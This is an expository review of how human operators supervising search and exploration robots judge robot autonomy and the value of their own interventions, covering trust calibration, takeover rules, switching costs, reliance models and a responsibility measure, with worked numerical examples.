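# How robot operators judge autonomy and the value of their own interventions

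## What operators judge, and how the judgment can be wrong

Robots that map tunnels or search collapsed buildings usually have an operator, a person outside who supervises one or more robots and can take over or redirect them. The operator mostly watches, and the hard part is deciding when to intervene. Suppose a tracked robot reaches a gap barely wider than its own body. It edges forward, backs off and halts. The operator's map has stopped growing and the camera shows rock. She can drive the robot through with a joystick, or click a waypoint (a spot on the map for the robot to reach) on the far side. She can also wait, since the robot may find a way through by itself. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, ran a simulator study of similar situations, in which a robot was stuck in a narrow tunnel, hesitated at an intersection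 or failed on a slope. Driving by joystick and placing a waypoint are both manual interventions, which are any acts by which the operator replaces or changes what the robot would have done.

An operator forms four beliefs. The first is how likely the robot is to clear a gap like this unaided. The second is how well she would drive it herself, over this video link and with this delay. The third is how valuable this particular intervention would be, which depends on the first two and on other factors, such as what her other robots do while she is busy. The fourth, formed after the mission, is how much of the result was due to her, and it may affect how readily she takes control next time.

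Operators overrate a capability when they believe it is greater than it measurably is, and underrate it when they believe it is smaller. The measure of an intervention is its contribution, which is the result with the intervention minus the result the machine would have reached without it.

An operator can be right about some of the four beliefs and wrong about others. Suppose an operator who knows she drives very well takes a robot through a gap in twenty seconds and counts this as a rescue. Left alone, the robot would have finished replanning and gone through ten seconds later, so she saved ten seconds, less whatever the other robots lost while she looked away from them. She was right about her driving and may have been right about the robot's general record, but she overrated the intervention. Even a clumsy driver can add a great deal when the robot is truly stuck, because it would otherwise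 sit there until the mission ends.

Experience does little to correct this mistake, because the operator sees only what happened when she intervened. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people do or don't depend on machines, Lee and See point out that an operator who has taken manual control can no longer watch the automation act. A successful takeover therefore gives her good evidence that she drove well, but almost none about whether the robot would have done worse on its own.

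An operator's share of the result is a separate matter. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, study people who classify events with a machine's advice. They measure the person's unique share, which is the part of the variation in her decisions that the machine's output does not explain. It runs from 0, where the machine's output fixes every decision, to 1, where her decisions are independent of it. The share does not measure whether she improved the results. Someone who ignored good advice and tossed a coin would score 1 while making the results worse, and someone who overruled the machine only twice a year, correctly both times, would score close to 0 but might have prevented two disasters. Douer and Meyer also separate causal responsibility, meaning what the person contributed to the outcome, from role responsibility,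 meaning the duties assigned to her. An operator who was formally in charge all day can easily confuse the two.

### Levels of autonomy

What an operator does when intervening depends on how much the robot does unaided. In teleoperation, the lowest level of autonomy, a person drives the robot directly. In full autonomy, the highest level, the robot receives no human input during the task. In directed autonomy, which lies between the two, the robot plans and moves by itself while the operator assigns tasks or marks some areas as more or less urgent. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that offered all three, plus waypoint navigation. The Australian research agency CSIRO and its partners built it for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in which teams of robots searched unknown underground courses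 for objects. In the system's directed mode, the robots bid among themselves for tasks. The operator could add a task, or draw a region on the map to change the priority of exploring it or of following paths that crossed it.

The team that won the competition called its approach supervised autonomy. According to *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), the human supervisor at first told each robot where to go and how to get there, but eventually coordinated the group and set waypoints only as a last resort. Operators therefore need to judge separately for each task whether they can help. An operator may know better than the robots which cavern to explore but be worse than they are at working out how to get into it.

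In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, Beer, Fisk and Rogers propose a finer scale of autonomy. They split a task into sensing, planning and acting, and ask who does each.

| Level | Senses | Plans | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual teleoperation | person | person | person |
| 2. Action support | both | person | both |
| 3. Assisted teleoperation | both | person | both |
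| 4. Batch processing | both | person | robot |
| 5. Decision support | both | both | robot |
| 6. Shared control, human initiative | both | both | robot |
| 7. Shared control, robot initiative | both | both | robot |
| 8. Supervisory control | both | robot | robot |
| 9. Executive control | robot | robot, toward a goal the person may set | robot |
| 10. Full autonomy | robot | robot | robot |

Rows with the same allocation differ in who starts the exchange. At level 6 the person watches and steps in when the robot has trouble, which is the situation at the gap. At level 7 the robot asks for help. Directed autonomy falls roughly at levels 8 and 9. Beer and colleagues apply the term "shared control" to robots that do all the acting themselves. In the stricter sense, the person and the machine both act on the same movement or decision at the same time, as in assisted teleoperation, when the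 robot swerves away from a wall while the person steers.

A robot's place on this scale depends on the task. Beer and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, which is autonomous if the task is vacuuming a flat floor but only partly so if the task includes emptying the dirt bin. The word "autonomous" also has more than one meaning. *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction* (Kim, Anthis and Sebo, 2024) distinguishes six forms of autonomy, including operational, cognitive and physical autonomy. Many writers use a coarser scale, and the review *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses three levels (teleoperation, semi-autonomy and full autonomy).

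One common measure of autonomy is the percentage of time the robot works without intervention. Beer and colleagues warn that misplaced trust, a poor interface or a slow user can change this figure. This is a serious problem for studying operators' beliefs, because a nervous operator who grabs the joystick every minute makes the robot look less autonomous, and the lower figure then seems to justify her nervousness.

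### Trust, self-confidence, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. For an operator, this means believing that the machine will do the task well. Self-confidence is her belief that she would do the task well by hand. Reliance is the behavior of leaving the task to the machine or following its output.

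Trust influences whether operators rely on automation, but it doesn't determine it. An operator with four robots may leave one she distrusts running on its own because another has just tipped over. She may also trust an automatic mode completely but not use it because she has no time to set it up. Lee and See list workload, perceived risk, the effort of engaging the automation and self-confidence among the factors that combine with trust to affect reliance. A count of takeovers is therefore a poor measure of trust.

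Calibration is the match between a belief about capability and the measured capability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Self-confidence can be judged the same way, against the person's own manual performance. Lee and See also describe resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment. For example, an operator might be right that the robot succeeds at most obstacles, but trust it equally in wide corridors and tight gaps. Her trust would be well calibrated on average, but it wouldn't help her decide what to do at a particular gap.

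People can also be wrong about their own calibration. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, surveyed users of AI software, partly about whether their trust matched the system's performance. Rehman notes that the answers measure perceived calibration, which may differ from actual calibration, and that assessing calibration directly requires independent evidence of how the system performs. An operator's claim that she knows when to trust her robot likewise needs to be checked against the robot's performance.

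### How researchers measure the beliefs

Researchers mostly study operators' judgments by asking about them. Jiang and colleagues had participants rate their confidence in their interventions from 1 to 10, say whether they had stepped in early, late or on time, and explain why they had intervened. Ratings are easy to collect and allow comparisons between people, or of one person before and after a mission. But a rating of 8 out of 10 doesn't correspond to any measure of the robot's performance, so researchers can't tell whether it is too high. They can check an estimated success rate. If an operator says the robot would clear six gaps in ten, researchers can have it attempt the gaps and count how many it clears.

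Operators' choices of control mode show what they do when the decision has consequences, but the same choice can have several reasons. Someone who keeps using the joystick may distrust the robot, think highly of her own driving, or simply find switching tedious. Interviews can help separate these reasons, though people may make them sound neater in hindsight.

It also matters exactly what people are asked. *Toward RAPS* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale, which has fifteen statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three statements cover each of five components: the ability to sense, to plan, to act, to pursue a goal, and to do so without outside control. Typical statements are "The robot is able to plan its behavior" and "The robot makes its own choices." The average rating is the score for perceived autonomy,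 an improvement on earlier work that relied on a single question about how autonomous a system seemed.

The scale measures perceived autonomy, not perceived competence, and has no item on how often the robot succeeds. A robot could score high for making its own choices even if it drove into a ditch, and could lose points for sensibly stopping to ask about a doubtful gap. In the scale's first trial, a robot collected resources for a player in a game. In some rounds it asked questions whose answers it did not need, so as to appear less autonomous than it was and keep the human alert. Its autonomy ratings were lower in those rounds, although its abilities had not changed. Sousa Silva and colleagues call the validation preliminary, and the goal items in particular may need rework. A study of whether operators overrate or underrate a robot would need to pair such a scale with a question about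 how well the robot does the job.

Researchers need a separate comparison for each belief to determine whether operators overrate the machine or themselves. An operator's belief about the machine should be compared with how the machine performs alone on the same task in the same conditions. Self-confidence should be compared with the operator's manual performance through the same interface, since someone who drives well with a clear view may drive badly over a laggy video link. For the operator's share of the result, Douer and Meyer compare three quantities: the share that a perfectly rational and fully informed person would have, the share implied by the operator's observed decisions, and the share she reports. She misjudges her role if the reported share differs from the observed one, while a gap between the observed and ideal shares is a sign that she used the machine badly.

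An intervention's contribution is hard to measure because the robot either gets help or it doesn't, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Jiang and colleagues get around this by showing every participant the same recorded robot run. The simulation stops when the participant places a waypoint, and the researchers then run it forward to compare the area explored after the intervention with the area the robot covers when nobody intervenes. This makes the task less realistic, since each participant may intervene only once per mission and never sees the result.

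Without such a replay, researchers can compare similar cases. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) compares exploration progress after an intervention with progress when the robot carried on alone under closely matched conditions. Researchers can match cases only on what they recorded. If operators step in because of something they saw on the camera that is not in the data, the two sets of cases differ in a way the comparison does not account for.

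*Q-OIL* (2026) works at a smaller scale, on single corrections that people make while a simulated robot is learning a task. It scores both the human's action and the action the robot would have taken at that moment by estimating how well the task would go if every later action were the best possible. This isolates the correction, but it assumes flawless actions afterward, which neither the robot nor the operator may be able to deliver. Robinson and colleagues instead compare whole field missions with and without an operator. This captures everything the operator does, including the distraction and the mistakes, but it measures only her overall effect and can't isolate the value of a single joystick input.

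All of these judgments depend on what counts as the result. An intervention can help the robot explore more ground but damage one of its tracks. An operator who cares about the track and a researcher who counts the square meters explored may then disagree about how much the intervention contributed, even though neither has misjudged anything.

### What each error costs

An operator who underrates the robot, or overrates what she adds, will take over when she doesn't need to. This uses up her attention, which is limited. *NeBula* (2021), an account of another team's system for the Subterranean Challenge, warns that the workload of supervising many robots makes a single supervisor a bottleneck, even when the communication link is good. She may also damage the robot, since a tired or hurried person can drive it into a wall that its own planner would have avoided. Taking over unnecessarily can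 also become self-reinforcing. Lee and See describe a loop in which people do not use a system they distrust, so they learn little about what it can do and have little reason to trust it more. They call the rejection of capable automation disuse, and give the example of operators in some paper mills who refused to use automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

The opposite error is to leave a failing machine alone. An operator can do this because she overrates the machine or because she underrates the help she could give. A robot left alone in a tunnel may lose only a few minutes at a dead end, or it may roll over and end the mission. Lee and See describe graver cases of what they call misuse, meaning inappropriate reliance on automation. Pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take manual control even as it flew the aircraft into a crash. The crew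 of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground.

Missed failures of this kind attract investigators, but a needless takeover usually leaves nothing to investigate, because the robot gets through the gap and the intervention is logged as a success. A formal rule for when an operator should take over has to weigh how serious each error would be as well as how likely it is.

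## Theory of when to take control and of what a person adds

In its simplest form, the rule treats all failures as equally bad. An operator should take over when her expected success by hand in this situation, less the cost of switching, exceeds the machine's expected success in this situation:

*m*(*x*) − *c* > *a*(*x*)

Here *x* is the situation, *m*(*x*) is the probability that she would succeed by hand, *a*(*x*) is the probability that the robot would succeed alone, and *c* is the harm done by switching, expressed as an equivalent drop in the probability of success. Suppose she would get through the narrow gap 70 times in 100 and the robot 60 times. If the interruption would harm her other robots' work as much as a 15-point drop in success would here, she should leave the robot alone.

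The rule compares success in one situation, which overall success rates can predict poorly. Suppose the robot alone succeeds on 80% of tasks, the operator succeeds on 70%, and she takes over 20% of tasks. Ignore any loss from switching for now. She might take over at random, or she might choose tasks where the robot would succeed only 30% of the time.

| Per 100 tasks | Takeovers at random | Takeovers aimed at the robot's weak spots |
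|---|---|---|
| Robot's successes on the 80 tasks left to it | 64 | 74 |
| Operator's successes on her 20 takeovers | 14 | 14 |
| Team's successes | 78 | 88 |
| Robot's successes if it did all 100 alone | 80 | 80 |
| Operator's contribution | −2 | +8 |

The 74 in the second column is the robot's 80 successes across all 100 tasks minus the 6 it would achieve on the 20 hard ones. The operator is equally skilled in both columns, yet she lowers the team's success rate by 2 percentage points in the first and raises it by 8 in the second. Her contribution is the fraction of tasks she takes over multiplied by the difference between her success rate and the robot's on those tasks, which is 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.80) in the first column and 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.30) in the second.

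The example assumes that she still succeeds 70% of the time on the tasks the robot finds hard. If the loose rock is also hard for her and she succeeds on only 40% of those tasks, her contribution shrinks to 2 points. Below 30%, she lowers the team's result. Even a person who drives better than the robot overall can lower it, for example by succeeding 90% of the time on tasks where the robot would succeed 98% of the time.

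### What switching costs

*Learning to Switch Among Agents in a Team* (2020) divides the total cost of a run into the costs of what happens in the environment, of having a particular agent in control, and of each change of control. For an operator, the second cost continues as long as she drives, because her other robots go unwatched. The third arises when she takes over and has to work out where the robot is and which way it is facing.

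Switching has a downside, so the best choice depends partly on who is already in control. Suppose a switch does as much harm as losing 10 points of success. If the robot is driving, the operator should leave it in control even if she would do 5 points better on the next stretch. If she is driving, she should continue even if the robot would do 5 points better. Even a perfect operator would therefore be somewhat reluctant to switch, so reluctance is not in itself evidence of poor judgment.

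A takeover can also fail. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) allows for this when it compares the expected future loss with the human in control and with the machine in control. If switching takes the operator the same time whether or not the override works, she should try when the chance of success multiplied by the time a successful override would save exceeds the switching time. Say a stuck robot will lose 60 seconds if she leaves it alone and 20 if she drives it, and she needs 25 seconds to get her bearings. With a 90% chance that the override works, the expected saving is 36 seconds and she should try. If a bad link lowers the chance to 50%, the expected saving falls to 20 seconds and she should wait.

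When some mistakes are much worse than others, success rates aren't enough to decide whether a person or automation should do a task. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion for making this choice in failure detection. It uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the prior probability of a failure, the benefits of right decisions, and the losses from wrong ones.

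Suppose one slope in twenty would tip the robot over. The operator misses 20% of the dangerous slopes and halts needlessly on 10% of the safe ones. An automatic detector misses 10% of the dangerous slopes and halts needlessly on 30% of the safe ones. If a needless halt counts as a loss of 1 unit and a tip-over as a loss of 100, the expected loss per slope is about 1.10 for the operator and 0.79 for the detector, so the detector should do the job. If a tip-over counts as a loss of only 10, the figures are about 0.20 and 0.34, so the operator should do it, even though neither one's accuracy has changed.

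### Why experience may not correct the belief

To follow any of these rules, an operator needs to know how well the machine would handle the situation in front of her, but she can't see that if she takes over. She can't work it out from her own record either. In both columns of the example she succeeds on 14 of her 20 takeovers, so her record is the same whether she is helping or hurting.

If she counts all 14 as rescues, she overestimates her contribution in both cases, because the robot would have succeeded on 16 of the randomly chosen tasks and on 6 of the hard ones.

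She might instead compare her success when driving with the robot's success when she leaves it alone. If she takes over at random, this correctly shows that she is the weaker driver, at 70% against the robot's 80%. If she chooses her takeovers well, the comparison misleads her, because she leaves the robot the easier tasks. The robot succeeds on 74 of the 80 tasks she leaves to it, or 92.5%, so she appears to be 22.5 points worse than the robot, even though she did 40 points better than it would have on the tasks she took.

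How much an operator can learn also depends on the kind of automation. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, call automation mode-independent if people can see how capable it is when they are not using it. An air traffic controller, for example, can watch how well the radar works without acting on what it shows. People can see how capable mode-dependent automation is, such as a photocopier's automatic sorter, only when they use it. A robot's ability to drive itself is largely mode-dependent. The operator's own driving is too, because she can't find out how she would have handled a gap she left to the robot.

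The two kinds of error therefore produce different evidence. An operator who overrates the robot leaves it running and has a chance to see it fail, while one who underrates it can get caught in the loop of disuse that Lee and See describe. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, propose an outside prompt to break this loop. An operator could also sometimes leave the robot alone where she would normally step in, accepting a few worse results to find out whether it can manage without her.

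### Trust minus self-confidence

The takeover rule is normative, meaning that it gives the best choice for someone who knows the probabilities. Descriptive models try to predict what people really choose. The best known comes from Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, a doctoral dissertation supervised by Neville Moray, with whom Lee published the model in 1994. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, write out its equation, which in words is:

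automatic use now = φ × automatic use last time + *A*₁ × (trust − self-confidence) + *A*₂ × personal bias + random variation

Automatic use is the percentage of time the person leaves the machine in control. The constant φ is the inertia, which is how much present use depends on past use. *A*₁ and *A*₂ are weights, and the bias is a person's standing preference for one mode of control.

In an invented example, φ is 0.5, each point by which trust exceeds self-confidence on a ten-point scale adds 10 percentage points to automatic use, and the bias term adds 25. Someone whose trust exceeds her self-confidence by 2 points settles at 90% automatic use. If a run of faults then leaves her trust 2 points below her self-confidence, her automatic use falls over several rounds, to 50%, then 30%, then 20%, and approaches 10%. When fitted to data from people running a simulated plant, Lee's model accounted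 for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers.

The equation resembles the takeover rule, with beliefs in place of true probabilities. But the ratings usually describe the machine and the person in general, while the rule requires their chances of success in a particular situation. Suppose an operator correctly believes that the robot succeeds on 80% of tasks and that she succeeds on 70%. If she acts on those two beliefs alone, she leaves every task to the robot, and the team succeeds on 80%. The team would have reached 88% if she had taken over the tasks where she was more likely to succeed than the robot. Her beliefs are well calibrated, but their resolution is too poor to identify those tasks.

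### The decision field model

Gao and Lee keep the difference between trust and self-confidence but model how each forms. They start from decision field theory, a mathematical account of how a preference between uncertain options builds during deliberation until it crosses a threshold. The original theory covers single decisions, and they extend it to a series in which each choice affects what the person learns next.

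The model begins with the operator's beliefs about the machine's capability and her own. When she can observe a capability, her belief moves some of the way toward the true value at each step, and it moves faster if the interface is clear. When she can't, her belief drifts back toward whatever she believed at the start. Trust then follows the belief about the machine, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control:

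trust now = (1 − *s*) × trust before + *s* × belief about the machine + random variation

A small *s* means strong inertia. Preference for automatic mode is trust minus self-confidence. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual when her preference falls below −θ, and she returns to automatic only when it rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, she stays in her current mode.

In the simulated juice-pasteurizing plant that Gao and Lee used to check the model, people tended to spend either all or none of a four-minute trial in automatic control. The thresholds account for this pattern, which Lee and Moray's linear equation handles poorly. With θ at zero, the simulated operators switched modes constantly and the model explained only 6% of the variance. With θ too high, they never left the mode they first chose, and the model explained 4%. With an intermediate value, it explained 74%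 to 79% in the four conditions of the experiment. Gao and Lee chose the parameters partly by fitting them to the same data, so these percentages don't show how well the model would predict the behavior of new operators.

The model's most useful prediction is that operators who can't see that automation has recovered from a fault are more likely to stay in manual control, even when the automation is again the better choice. Gao and Lee simulated automation that outperforms manual control except during a period of faults. Until the faults ended, operators behaved alike whether they could observe the automation during manual control (mode-independent automation) or not (mode-dependent automation). Afterward, those who could observe it went back to using it. Gao and Lee suggest that this difference may explain why earlier experiments disagreed about whether reliance recovers after a failure.

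Inertia has a different cause here than in the takeover rule. Under that rule, a perfect operator stays in manual control when switching back would lose more than it gains, whereas Gao and Lee's operators can stay there because their belief about the machine is out of date.

Gao and Lee acknowledge that a single number for capability is too simple for many complex systems, and that many systems don't limit the operator to choosing between fully automatic and fully manual control. Both limits apply to a robot that drives well on gravel but badly on stairs, and whose operator can help by setting a waypoint without touching the joystick.

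### Over-trust and under-trust as wrong choices

Okamura and Yamada use four probabilities: the machine's true chance of success, the user's estimate of it (which they treat as trust), the user's true chance of success by hand, and her estimate of that (which corresponds to self-confidence). They first define over-trust and under-trust by the accuracy of trust, as Lee and See define overtrust and distrust. Because trust is hard to measure, they then replace these definitions with ones based on comparisons:

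- Over-trust: the user thinks the machine is better than she is, when in fact she is better.
- Under-trust: the user thinks she is better than the machine, when in fact the machine is better.

The change is larger than it looks because the revised definitions classify choices and no longer cover whether trust is accurate. For example, a robot might succeed 80% of the time and four operators might each succeed 70% of the time.

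| Estimate of the robot | Estimate of herself | Choice | By accuracy of trust | By comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70% | robot | over-trust | no error |
| 65% | 50% | robot | under-trust | no error |
| 60% | 70% | manual | under-trust | under-trust |
| 80% | 90% | manual | no error | under-trust |

The operator in the last row is exactly right about the robot but wrong about her own driving. Her error still counts as under-trust under the revised definition. A system built on these definitions might therefore try to reassure her about the robot, when she needs accurate feedback on her driving.

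Okamura and Yamada infer a user's beliefs from her behavior. If she relies on the machine, they conclude that her trust in it exceeds her self-confidence, and if she works by hand, they conclude the reverse. This inference lets software monitor her without interrupting her with questions, but it ignores other reasons for her choice, such as the effort of switching. The method also needs outside estimates of how well she and the machine actually perform, which are easier to get in a simulator than in a collapsed building.

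### When trust and self-confidence affect each other

In Lee and Moray's equation, only the difference between trust and self-confidence matters, so someone who rates both at 9 should behave like someone who rates both at 2. Williams, Yuh and Jain found otherwise in an online game where 340 people steered a penguin past obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, players could switch on an assistant that amplified or damped their mouse movements. After each round, they rated their trust and self-confidence.

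The researchers then fitted a model in which each player's trust and self-confidence are either high or low, and the level of each affects how the other changes. Players with high self-confidence used the assistant about 89% of the time when their trust was high and about 10% when it was low. Players with low self-confidence used it close to 50% of the time whether their trust was high or low. Under the difference model, these players would instead use the assistant when they trusted it and refuse it when they didn't.

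The coupled model also predicted players' choices better than the plain difference between the two ratings did. On a standard measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the model scored 0.72 and the plain difference scored 0.58. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because the researchers had fitted its 152 parameters to these players' data, while the plain difference had none to fit. However, cross-validation showed little sign of overfitting.

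Williams, Yuh and Jain also use the model to study how people assign credit. After a round that went better with a damping assistant available, players low in both trust and self-confidence almost always moved to high trust but remained low in self-confidence. The researchers infer that these players credited the assistant. After a worse round, such players' trust also rose while their self-confidence stayed low, which the researchers interpret as players blaming themselves. If so, people who doubt themselves may underrate their own contribution whether a round goes well or badly.

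The evidence for this part of the model is weaker than the evidence for the choice probabilities. The model estimates trust mainly from whether players used the assistant, and unsure players used it about half the time in either trust state. It is therefore hard to tell from their behavior which state they were in or when they moved between states.

### Models from 2025

Recent models differ over whether taking control changes what a person believes about the machine. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people chose, in each of 60 trials, whether to let a simulated hospital robot deliver medicine by itself or to drive it there. The model is built to record no outcome for the robot when the person drives, so those trials add no evidence about the robot. Fitted to data from 16 participants, the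 model estimates that a person with low trust who drives always remains at low trust, while one who sends the robot has a 21% chance of regaining high trust if it succeeds.

These estimates imply that trust recovers slowly. On simple deliveries, participants with low trust sent the robot about half the time, and it succeeded on 75% of its trips. Multiplying these two figures by the estimated chance that a success restores trust gives about an 8% chance per trial of regaining trust this way. In the model, high trust also falls to low in 86% of cases after manual control. That figure is less reliable because people with high trust hardly ever chose to drive, and those who did may already have been losing trust.

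The scoring in this experiment allows participants' choices to be compared with the normative rule. A robot success earned 50 points, a robot failure cost 100, and a manual delivery earned 30. At a 75% success rate, sending the robot earned 12.5 points on average, less than driving manually. The robot would have needed to succeed about 87% of the time to match manual driving. Yet participants in the high-trust state sent the robot on every simple delivery and on 91% of the complex ones. Driving took effort that the score did not count, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a model can predict such choices well even if they are not good ones.

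*A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) replaces self-confidence with perceived risk and workload. In its model, a driver uses the automation if her trust is above a personal threshold, her perceived risk is below a second threshold, or her workload is above a third. She can therefore rely on automation she distrusts, which the difference between trust and self-confidence can't explain. Among 16 people in a driving simulator, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for most participants' switches, and workload mattered for only one. The drivers had no second task, so workload had little chance to affect their choices.

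To keep their model small, Jeevanandam and Jain assume that trust changes the same way whether the automation is on or off. That may be reasonable for a few minutes of driving, but it leaves out the process that keeps Gao and Lee's operators in manual control.

Another simplification in many models is that trust rises after good performance at the same rate as it falls after bad performance. The model in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) estimates the two responses separately, so it can represent people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. For these people, one visible failure could outweigh many successes, and if they then take over, they see few further successes.

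All these models assume that beliefs or feelings of some kind drive reliance, but *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) gives some reason to doubt this. Participants judged whether a picture contained more blue or more orange, saw a machine's answer, and could then change their own. For one group the machine's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, and for the other it fell from 100% to 50%. Participants' willingness to switch to the machine's answer broadly followed its reliability, moving in different directions in the two groups, while their ratings of trust and self-confidence stayed flat. The trend within each group was weak, and only the difference between the groups was statistically clear. Still, people may respond to a machine's quality in ways that their ratings don't pick up. Unlike an operator holding the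 joystick, these participants saw the machine's answer every time, whether or not they used it.

### The unique share

None of these models measures how far the decisions are the person's own, as the unique share does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, derive it from information theory. Let *Y* be the machine's output, such as "target" or "no target", and *X* the action the person chooses. The entropy *H*(*X*) measures how uncertain an observer is about *X* before it happens:

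*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

It is 1 bit if the person picks each of two actions half the time, and 0 if she always picks the same one. The conditional entropy *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer knows the machine's output. If the machine's output and the person's own judgment are the only things that affect her action, whatever uncertainty remains must come from her. Her unique share is the remaining fraction:

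unique share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*)

To calculate it from a table of how often each pair of output and action occurs, one uses the fact that the uncertainty about the pair equals the uncertainty about *Y* plus the uncertainty about *X* once *Y* is known. In symbols, *H*(*X*,*Y*) = *H*(*Y*) + *H*(*X*|*Y*), and therefore:

unique share = [*H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*)] / *H*(*X*)

The first equation in Douer and Meyer's 2019 paper subtracts *H*(*X*) in the numerator where it should subtract *H*(*Y*). The error makes no difference when the two entropies are equal, but otherwise it can produce a share above 1, which is impossible. Suppose a machine raises an alarm half the time, and a person acts on one alarm in five and never acts without one. The correct formula gives a share of 0.77, while the misprinted one gives 1.90.

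If a machine has two equally likely outputs and a person agrees with it 90% of the time, whichever output it gives, then *H*(*X*) is 1 bit, *H*(*X*|*Y*) is 0.47 bits, and her share is 0.47. If she agrees 98% of the time, her share is 0.14. The share is different from the percentage of cases in which she overrules the machine. Overruling it 10% of the time gives her a share of nearly half, but always doing the opposite of what it recommends gives her a share of 0, because the machine's output still determines everything she does.

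The share doesn't measure benefit, so the same share can accompany opposite results. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time and the person overrules it in 10% of cases, equally often for each of its two outputs. If she overrules exactly its mistakes, the team is right every time. If she overrules only correct outputs, the team is right 80% of the time. Her share is 0.47 in both cases, but her contribution is +10 points in the first and −10 in the second.

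A sensible operator can have a small share. Douer and Meyer work out the ideal share using signal detection theory, which describes how people and machines pick out a signal from noise. The theory separates detection sensitivity, *d′* (how well they tell the two apart), from the cutoff (how much evidence they require before reporting a signal). A rational person with a machine's help uses two cutoffs, a lower one after an alarm and a higher one when there is none.

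Suppose 20% of events are signals, and missing a signal is as bad as reporting a false one. Working alone, a person should report a signal only if what she sees is at least four times as likely to come from a signal as from noise. Now suppose she has a machine whose alarm raises the probability of a signal to 80% and whose silence lowers it to 5%. After an alarm, she should report a signal unless her own evidence favors noise by more than four to one. After silence, she should report one only if her evidence favors a signal by at least nineteen to one. A better machine moves these cutoffs further apart, so her own evidence changes the answer less often. Douer and Meyer conclude that a person often contributes little even when she formally has major functions, and they later tested such predictions in the laboratory.

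The ideal calculation assumes that the operator is rational, knows how good the machine is, and draws on information independent of the machine's. The formula also assumes that the pattern of decisions stays stable. An operator's decisions change while she is still learning when to trust her robot, so a single figure for her whole first week would mix different habits.

Douer and Meyer contrast their measure with an earlier one that assigns responsibility for a single past event. The earlier measure counts how many other things would have had to be different for a person's action to decide the outcome. If that number is *N*, the person's responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). For example, when three supervisors vote unanimously to stop a robot and a majority is enough, one other vote would have had to change for any one supervisor's vote to be decisive, so each supervisor's responsibility is one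 half. Douer and Meyer prefer an average over many possible events because it can help designers compare systems before anything has gone wrong. The earlier measure is closer to an operator's question after a mission, since it depends on what would have happened otherwise, but like theirs, it does not measure whether the outcome was good.

An operator's influence and the benefit she brings differ most when the robot can identify the tasks it is likely to fail. Suppose the robot in the takeover example displays a warning on exactly the 20% of tasks where it would succeed only 30% of the time. An operator who takes over exactly when the warning appears raises the team's success from 80% to 88%. Because the warning determines all her decisions about when to take over, her unique share in them is 0. Another operator who ignores the warnings and takes over at random has a unique share of 1, but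 lowers the team's success to 78%.

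## Laboratory experiments on choosing manual or automatic control

The takeover rule depends on the machine's chance of success and the person's. Operators can't look these up when a robot is working in a collapsed building, but in a laboratory a researcher can set the machine's chance, measure the person's, and test whether people's beliefs and choices fit them. The tasks are simple, such as running a simulated plant, sorting bars by length or comparing photographs of faces. Most involve no robot, but they resemble robot supervision because people must choose between their own judgment and a machine's.

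### Staying in manual control

Experiments with the simulated pasteurization plant behind Lee and Moray's model also gave an early sign that people treat manual and automatic control differently. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) describes how operators behaved before severe accidents in the plant. They switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control. They continued by hand even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

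Keyboard effort can't explain this, since engaging the automation took as many keystrokes as a manual command. Lee and Moray conclude that operators were biased toward persisting with manual control. But switching has other burdens besides keystrokes, and, like Gao and Lee's simulated operators, these people may also have had little evidence that the automation would do better. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the people who stayed with a failing mode believed it was the better one.

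Lee's dissertation, which covers four experiments on the plant, adds that a fault affected trust over several later trials. It also links the personal bias in his equation to operators' general attitudes toward automation, so some of the readiness to take over probably comes from the person rather than the particular machine. Operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, so distrust can use up an operator's attention even if she never touches the joystick.

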